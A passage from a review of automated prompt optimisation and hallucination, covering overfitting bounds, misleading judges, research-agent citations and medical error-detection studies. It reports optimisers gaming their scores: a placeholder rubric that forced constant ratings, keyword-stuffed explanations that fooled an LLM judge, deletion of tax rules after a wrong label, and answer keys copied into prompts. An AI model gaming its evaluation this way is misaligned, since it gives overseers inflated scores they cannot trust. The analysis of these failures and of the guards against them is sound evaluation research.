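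Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found overfitting even when the task stayed the same. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Ethos, the hate-speech dataset that Agarwal and colleagues also used. A handwritten prompt, "Does this input contain hate speech?", had a test error of 14.5%. APO, optimising for accuracy, produced a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its training error was 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, hardly better than the handwritten prompt's.

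They had better results when they penalised unusual prompts, using a mathematical limit on how far a prompt can overfit. In its standard form, with a chance of at least 1 − *δ*,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(*m*/*δ*)) / 2*m*],

where *m* is the number of training examples and *P* is the probability that a language model would write this prompt after reading a short description of the task. A long, peculiar prompt has a tiny *P* and so needs more examples to support it. With 160 examples and *δ* = 0.1, the added term is about 28 points for "Is this hate speech?" and 53 points for APO's long question.

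These limits are very loose. The tightest one that Madras and colleagues obtained guaranteed an error below 47%, when the measured test error was 11%. But a refined version of the formula worked well as a penalty during optimisation. It produced the prompts "Is this hate speech?", with a test error of 11.2%, and "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)", with 10.4%.

The one-sentence prompt's 10.4% error is an accuracy of 89.6%. PromptWizard's much longer Ethos prompt, which includes examples, reasoning and a persona, scored 89.4%. The results came from different models and possibly different test comments, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to check whether a short prompt does just as well before adding anything to it.

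### When the measure is wrong

A wrong measure can be more harmful than a noisy one because the optimiser follows it consistently. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task better.

A flawed score can mislead the optimiser when its errors favour some answers over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that gives every answer the same unearned bonus still ranks them correctly, so the optimiser makes the right choice.

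In one of several examples from Wahi's field study, a language model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser promoted the placeholder as the best version so far.

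Always giving a score of 3 can produce a lower average error than a real judge because 3 is near the middle of the scale. Suppose human reviewers give four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge's average error is 1 point, while scoring everything 3 gives an average error of only half a point. Yet identical scores provide no information about which code is better. Counting an unreadable reply as a failure would have prevented the error.

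A wrong label did more direct harm in the compliance work. A program that imported human reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. It gave this label to a contract that lacked legally required tax clauses. The system under test correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the wrong label and counted the report as an error. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

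Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong answers in the training data barely affected the optimised prompts. The tasks may explain the difference. Their prompts mostly encouraged general habits such as reasoning first, which a wrong label can't contradict. A compliance prompt contains specific rules, and a wrong label can make a correct rule look like the cause of a failure. The leave tool is closer to the compliance case. If the answer key wrongly allowed seven unused days to carry over, an optimiser might well remove the five-day limit.

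An optimiser can also find a flaw in the scoring without being directed to it. Wahi used an LLM judge to compare the system's explanations with those of human reviewers, and the judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

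The failure most relevant to hallucination is a score that rewards answers for sounding sourced. For example, a judge of the leave tool's answers might give higher scores to those with phrases such as "according to the handbook". An optimiser could then raise the score by requiring that phrase in every answer, including invented ones, which would make the inventions harder for employees to recognise.

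A score computed by ordinary code can also be flawed. One of Wahi's scoring rules compared the passage the system quoted with the passage a reviewer marked. It divided the number of words they shared by the number that appeared in either, and failed anything below 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the system quoted only the 15 that mattered, the quotation would score 0.375 and fail. Optimising against this rule can therefore favour prompts that make the system quote more than it needs.

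In some runs, agents also scored highly by finding stored answers instead of doing the work.

Tuning the judge runs into the same problems as tuning a prompt. Wahi tuned the code judge on 15 repositories, where it matched the human ratings exactly on 12 (80%). On the full set of 54, it matched the reference ratings on 28 (51.9%), which means it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). However, human engineers had rated only the original 15. A model tuned to imitate them had rated the rest, and errors in its ratings may explain part of the drop.

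Making the judge write its reasons before its rating instead of after was the only change that clearly improved it. With the same rubric, agreement rose from 23 repositories to 28.

A trick that raises the score does more damage in a prompt than in a single answer, because the prompt goes into every later call. Wahi notes, however, that prompts are easier than model weights to read, compare and restore to an earlier version. But reading a prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to it. In the field study, an instruction not to look for missing files worked in only two of four problem cases when it was placed below an older, conflicting instruction. It worked in all four when it was moved to the top and marked as taking priority.

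### Guards against a misleading score

One of the guards Wahi proposes is a frozen set of held-out cases. The program sets these cases aside once, at the start, and afterwards reads only their pass rate, not the failed cases. One of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments justifies this strictness. An optimised prompt scored 73.4% on 64 hidden test items, but the score was 95.3% when they gave the optimiser the same items as feedback.

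The held-out sets in the field study were too small to show much. Most had four to eight cases, so one case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi used no held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes this as evidence that the gain generalises, but the held-out gain was only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test could change a result by one case.

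Using separate models to draft and judge changes is another guard. The drafting model can't see the scoring program, so it can't as easily search for flaws in the scoring. But when the judge rejects a draft, the drafting model gets the objections and up to three attempts to address them. Wahi acknowledges that a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to that judge.

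The mechanical checks overrule the judge and limit each change to one new example and, normally, two edits to the instructions. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counts 13 cases in which the automatic guards rejected or reversed a change. In one of them, the judge had approved a change that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count includes the empty rubric, but according to the account of that incident, a human audit caught it, so the true number may be slightly lower.

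To limit overfitting, the judge rejects examples that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. It also has to consider whether a new rule would still be right with entirely different test cases. "Carry over at most five days" passes because the rule comes from the handbook. "Employees who started in September get eight days" may match every training case, but it would be wrong if the handbook's monthly allowance changed, and it doesn't help anyone who started in June. No mechanical check can make this decision, because two rules can have the same wording and differ only in where they came from.

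Wahi also adds a test case that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score is a warning. For the leave tool, this could be a question whose answer key contains a number found nowhere in the handbook. The company would have to keep this case out of the optimiser's feedback, or the optimiser might try to fix the failure by adding the false number to the prompt.

### What the guards miss

These guards work best against changes that break a format, exceed a limit or lower the pass rate, and are much weaker when a bad change raises it. The prompt full of keywords was valid text, and it would have scored just as well on held-out cases marked by the same judge. Someone had to measure the precision of the system's findings separately to see that nothing had improved.

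Wahi lists other faults of the judge as unsolved. In one contract, the system correctly reported an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for not reporting a stray semicolon instead. In another case, the judge rejected a correct explanation because it was worded differently from the reviewer's. No simple program can determine which of two contract faults is more serious, or whether two explanations mean the same thing.

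The study has a single author and reports single runs on mostly small suites. It is good evidence that these failures can happen, since one clear case is enough to show that, but it doesn't show how often they happen or how many the guards would prevent elsewhere.

Wrong labels are probably the hardest fault to guard against. Accepting a change only if the pass rate holds would also have let through the deletion of the tax rules, because the wrong label made the deletion look like an improvement. A second judge using the same label would have agreed. To find the mistake, a person has to compare the label with the contract. Checking every label may be impractical, but a reviewer could start with the cases that prompted any edit that deletes or weakens a rule.

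## Evidence from research agents, medicine and commercial tools

Optimised prompts have improved results on some tasks close to real work, such as citing sources and finding errors in medical notes. But few of the studies count invented statements, and the best count comes from a study where people edited the prompts by hand.

### A research agent that cites its sources

A deep-research agent is a program that searches documents and writes a report with citations. These agents often cite a real page that doesn't support the claim. This is a faithfulness hallucination, and the citation makes the claim look as if someone had checked it.

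Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to rewrite the two prompts of one such agent. One prompt covers planning and the structure of the report, and the other covers searching. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts. Each report received a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = *A* × (0.25 *L* + 0.30 *R* + 0.30 *S* + 0.15 *N*).

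*A* is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, so a report without it scores zero regardless of its citations. *L* is the share of citations that lead to a page in the agent's fixed collection of documents. *R* is the share whose page is relevant to the claim, and *S* is the share whose page supports the claim. *N* marks the numbering. Language models judge *R* and *S*, and they decide *A* in close cases.

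Suppose a report gives the right answer and has ten working, correctly numbered citations. Eight of the cited pages are relevant, but only five support the claims they are cited for. The report scores 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.79, so a report can earn a fairly high reward even when half of its citations don't support its claims.

GEPA used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The researchers tested the winning prompts on 500 held-out tasks. The three sets shared no topics. The average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The reward improved on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Two more runs of the optimiser gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

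On 200 of the held-out tasks, Lumer and colleagues also reported each part of the score.

| Part of the score | Original prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (*A*) | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| Working links (*L*) | 0.827 | 0.913 |
| Relevant page (*R*) | 0.804 | 0.898 |
| Page supports the claim (*S*) | 0.527 | 0.622 |
| Numbering (*N*) | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Whether a citation supports its claim is the closest of these to a measure of hallucination. The share of citations that didn't support their claims fell from about 47% to 38%, which is a useful improvement but leaves many unsupported claims. The reward also leaves out uncited claims, so an agent could raise its score by not citing sources for doubtful claims.

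### Memorised answers in the winning prompts

The two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the final text is an answer key. GEPA's rewriting model had seen the training tasks and copied questions, answers and source addresses into the prompts. Several of the copied answers don't match the correct ones in the dataset. A short script could have found these errors by comparing each entry with the training data, but GEPA has no such check.

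The answer key seems not to have helped. The optimised prompts gained 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about as much as on new topics. Twenty-four questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, since the margin of error is about 0.13 if the results varied as much as in the main test. Better evidence is that 92% of answers were right with both sets of prompts. The agent could already find most of the answers, so a list of them could add little.

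On the validation tasks the reward rose by 0.202, about two and a half times the held-out gain. Memorised training answers are unlikely to explain the difference, because the validation questions were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute it mainly to choosing the prompt that scored best by luck on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge, which fits what Hu and Tang found.

An answer key can still do harm later, because entries such as a central bank's policy date may become false while they stay in the prompt.

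### What produced the gain

The rest of the winning text is mostly general rules. They require the agent to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the page supports the specific claim, and cite only pages in the collection. Most address a fault identified in the feedback, such as a broken link or an unsupported claim.

Lumer and colleagues tested whether this detail mattered by giving GEPA a single total score instead of separate comments on each part. The reward on 120 held-out tasks rose by an average of 0.075 with separate comments and fell by 0.021 with the single score. There were only two runs of each kind, and a fall that small could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the single score brought no gain. Scoring every answer three times gave a gain of 0.059, which was no improvement on 0.075, though the two runs agreed more closely.

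This is fairly direct evidence for guided rewriting, although the study has no control like Chen's, which only tries many prompts.

The researchers also report that a "hand-written" version of the rules recovered 57% of the gain (0.047 of 0.083) on 100 tasks. This version is the winning prompts without the answer key and two citation examples, so it doesn't show that a person would have thought of the rules without the optimiser, although anyone can now copy them. Neither the 0.047 nor the remaining 0.036 is statistically significant by itself. If the answer key was useless, the shorter version should have scored as well as the full one, unless the two examples were helping or the shortfall was due to chance.

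### Errors that remained

After optimisation, sources still supported fewer than half of the citations in 59 of the 200 reports. In 173 cases the judge ruled that the source didn't support the specific claim, and in 165 that it covered the subject but lacked the exact fact. Only four cases involved a page that was inaccessible or outside the collection. A program that only checked whether links worked would have missed nearly all of these faults.

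The largest drops in reward came from the rule to put the answer first. It made the agent more assertive, so it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where the original version had hedged, and a report's reward could fall from about 0.9 to 0. Across the 200 tasks, the agent with the new prompts gained the right answer 12 times and lost it six times. The trade was worthwhile under this reward, which doesn't penalise guessing.

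The judges also slightly overstated how often citations supported their claims. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 45 citations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge had accepted a source that the researcher rejected. If this sample is typical, the judge overstates support by about 11 percentage points, and only about half of the citations actually support their claims after optimisation. The gain could still be real, since the same judge scored both versions. A second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, also found a gain, but on only 12 tasks.

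### Finding errors in medical notes

Two medical studies used automated optimisers to help a model decide whether a text contains a mistake. PromptWizard's validation call makes a similar check, but on examples instead of patients' notes.

The older study comes from MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a contest to find and correct errors in clinical texts. Seventeen teams took part, and one purpose was to make notes written by language models easier to check, according to Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues in *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task on Medical Error Detection*. Each text was either correct or contained one error that people had inserted. Some texts came from MedQA exam questions and others from real notes at University of Washington hospitals.

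*WangLab at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Toma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry, which used DSPy to choose instructions and examples for GPT-4. The entry correctly identified whether a text contained an error in 86.5% of cases, compared with 73.7% for the second-placed team. In later experiments, optimisation raised accuracy from 88.9% to 97.3% with GPT-4 and from 81.2% to 94.0% with GPT-3.5.

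Part of this success came from looking up answers. For the exam-based texts, the program searched MedQA for the most similar question and compared the text with the official answer. The organisers had made those texts from MedQA, so the program may often have found the original question. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that such leakage may have inflated the results. Toma and colleagues didn't measure the lookup's effect separately, but they think it may explain much of the performance. They also warn that the method might add errors to real notes, because doctors don't always choose the option an exam would mark as best.

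Their program for the hospital notes has a "quality control" step that rejects a correction if it shares too few words with the original sentence. The program then returns the original sentence, even though it has just flagged that sentence as wrong. This makes sense only because the contest's marking rewards similar wording and most errors involve a word or two. One note, for instance, has "hypervalinemia" instead of "hypokalemia" for a patient with low potassium. Toma and colleagues acknowledge that the step served the contest's metric more than it improved performance.

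In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used GEPA on the same collection of texts, without a lookup. They optimised the prompt on exam-based texts only, then tested it on held-out texts of both kinds. The table also includes the scores of two doctors from an earlier study.

| Who checked the texts | Exam-based texts (% correct) | Hospital notes (% correct) | Both (% correct) |
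|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, original prompt | 60.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, optimised prompt | 70.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| First doctor | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Second doctor | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |

Both models gained more on the hospital notes, although the optimiser was never given any. This is good evidence that the new instructions are useful beyond the tasks they came from. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters didn't benefit. The contest winner scored 86.5% on this collection with the help of its lookup, which is higher than the 78.5% that Myles and colleagues describe as the best result.

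Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B flagged an error in 76.2% of the correct exam-based texts. At that rate, a hospital where one note in 20 contained an error would get about 720 false alarms per 1,000 notes. The optimised prompts contain instructions to be conservative and to accept reasonable alternatives. False alarms fell substantially, but the models also missed slightly more real errors.

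PromptWizard's validation call also depends on a prompt, and poor wording could make the model reject sound examples or accept faulty ones. Someone with labelled examples could optimise that prompt in the same way. This might work less well than it did in these studies, where people inserted the errors, because models are worse at detecting their own errors.

### Writing medical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured hallucination directly, but they edited the prompts by hand instead of using an optimiser. In most of their 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations with family doctors. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those could have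 affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

One revision replaced general warnings with specific rules. The earlier prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death". The later one left this out, but asked for exact doses and quantities and told the model to write "unknown" when the status of a problem wasn't mentioned. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, a drop small enough to be chance, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The researchers compared the prompts on the same 25 consultations they had used to refine them, so the results don't show whether the improvement holds for new consultations.

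Another experiment used a chain-of-thought prompt that had the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript, then write the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with the earlier of the two prompts above. If the list omitted a fact or got one wrong, the second call, which wrote the note, had no good way to recover it. Errors can carry forward in the same way in PromptWizard, where each stage builds on text the model wrote in the previous one.

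Asgari and colleagues also tried a form of answer verification in which a second GPT-4 call reviewed and corrected the finished note, including in a test on a note with known errors. The article's main text does not report a separate result for this step. One of the experiments also introduced an "unknown" option along with the review, so any improvement in that experiment might not have come from the review.

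This evidence comes from Tortus AI and concerns its own product. All of the researchers worked for the company, which already used the baseline prompts. Outside doctors did the first round of labelling, but the company's senior clinicians settled the final labels. The team also had clinicians write some notes, which contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Warnings about false details

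A prompt can also warn the model that the text it receives may be wrong. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the detail. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate across six models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, did not significantly reduce the rate.

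*New model old risks* reports a similar test in which GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. A single warning prompt reduced this to 7.67%. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily safer by default, though it may follow a warning better. These rates don't measure whether a warning also makes a model doubt genuine findings.

These results also matter for synthetic examples. A false study in a worked example differs from an invented detail in a patient's case, but both require the model to reject part of its own prompt. PromptWizard's HbA1c example could do harm if models accept false studies in examples as readily as they accept invented details in cases.

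Changing the whole workflow can also reduce hallucination. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes a stroke-care system that uses several model agents. Its average hallucination rate was 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model, and it omitted less. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to any one step.

### What Microsoft publishes about PromptWizard

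Microsoft offers PromptWizard, a program by Agarwal and colleagues, as open-source code. Its product page is labelled "Experimental" but also describes automated prompt optimisation as practical for production teams. The page cites the 45 benchmark tasks from the paper as evidence. It gives no customer results or error rates from live use.

Some of Microsoft's claims are stronger than this evidence supports. Microsoft states on its product page that PromptWizard "consistently outperforms competing optimization methods", but other optimisers beat it on several tasks in the paper's main test. In a 2024 article on the work of Agarwal and colleagues, Microsoft also claims that the feedback loop "ensures that each iteration is better than the last". The published algorithm can't ensure this, because it never scores its last rewrites.

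Microsoft's product page and article for users describe the program's benefits in terms of accuracy, cost and time saved. Neither mentions hallucination or the validation step. The claim that validation filters out hallucinated reasoning comes from the research paper.

Lumer and colleagues cite advice on using GEPA from Decagon, which makes customer support agents. Decagon recommends having a leading model write the revisions, using about 20 to 100 sample tasks, and penalising length so that prompts don't keep growing. Lumer and colleagues' own results fit the advice on length, since the two longest versions of their prompts scored lower on validation than the winning version.

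### Comparisons with and without a check

None of these studies reports how many invented statements the same system produced with and without a validation step. The table compares the main studies on this and three other features that make evidence about hallucination more convincing.

| Study | Who or what changed the prompt | Held-out test | People rated the output | Measure of hallucination | Result with and without a check |
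|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues | GEPA | Yes | One researcher, small sample | For cited claims only | No |
| Toma and colleagues | DSPy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Myles and colleagues | GEPA | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asgari and colleagues | People | Not for the main comparisons | Yes, doctors | Yes | Tried, but not reported separately |
| Agarwal and colleagues | PromptWizard | Yes | No | No | No |

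The studies that used automated optimisers have better held-out tests than the study that used hand-edited prompts, which has a better measure of hallucination. Lumer and colleagues come closest to combining both strengths, but their system had no separate validation step, so they could not test the effect of removing one.

All of these tests also used prepared material. The research agent searched a fixed collection, the consultations were mock, and people had planted the errors in the clinical texts. None of the studies followed a deployed tool to see whether a validation step reduced the number of invented answers its users received.

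Many medical studies don't measure hallucination. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies, of which two counted hallucinations or errors and none followed the models in prospective clinical use. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies on summarising medical texts. Only two tested the model on data from other institutions or populations, and only one analysed the risk to patients. The hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, too wide a range for a company to use one of these figures for its own tool. To find the rate for the leave tool, someone would have to compare a sample of its real answers with the handbook and count the hallucinations.
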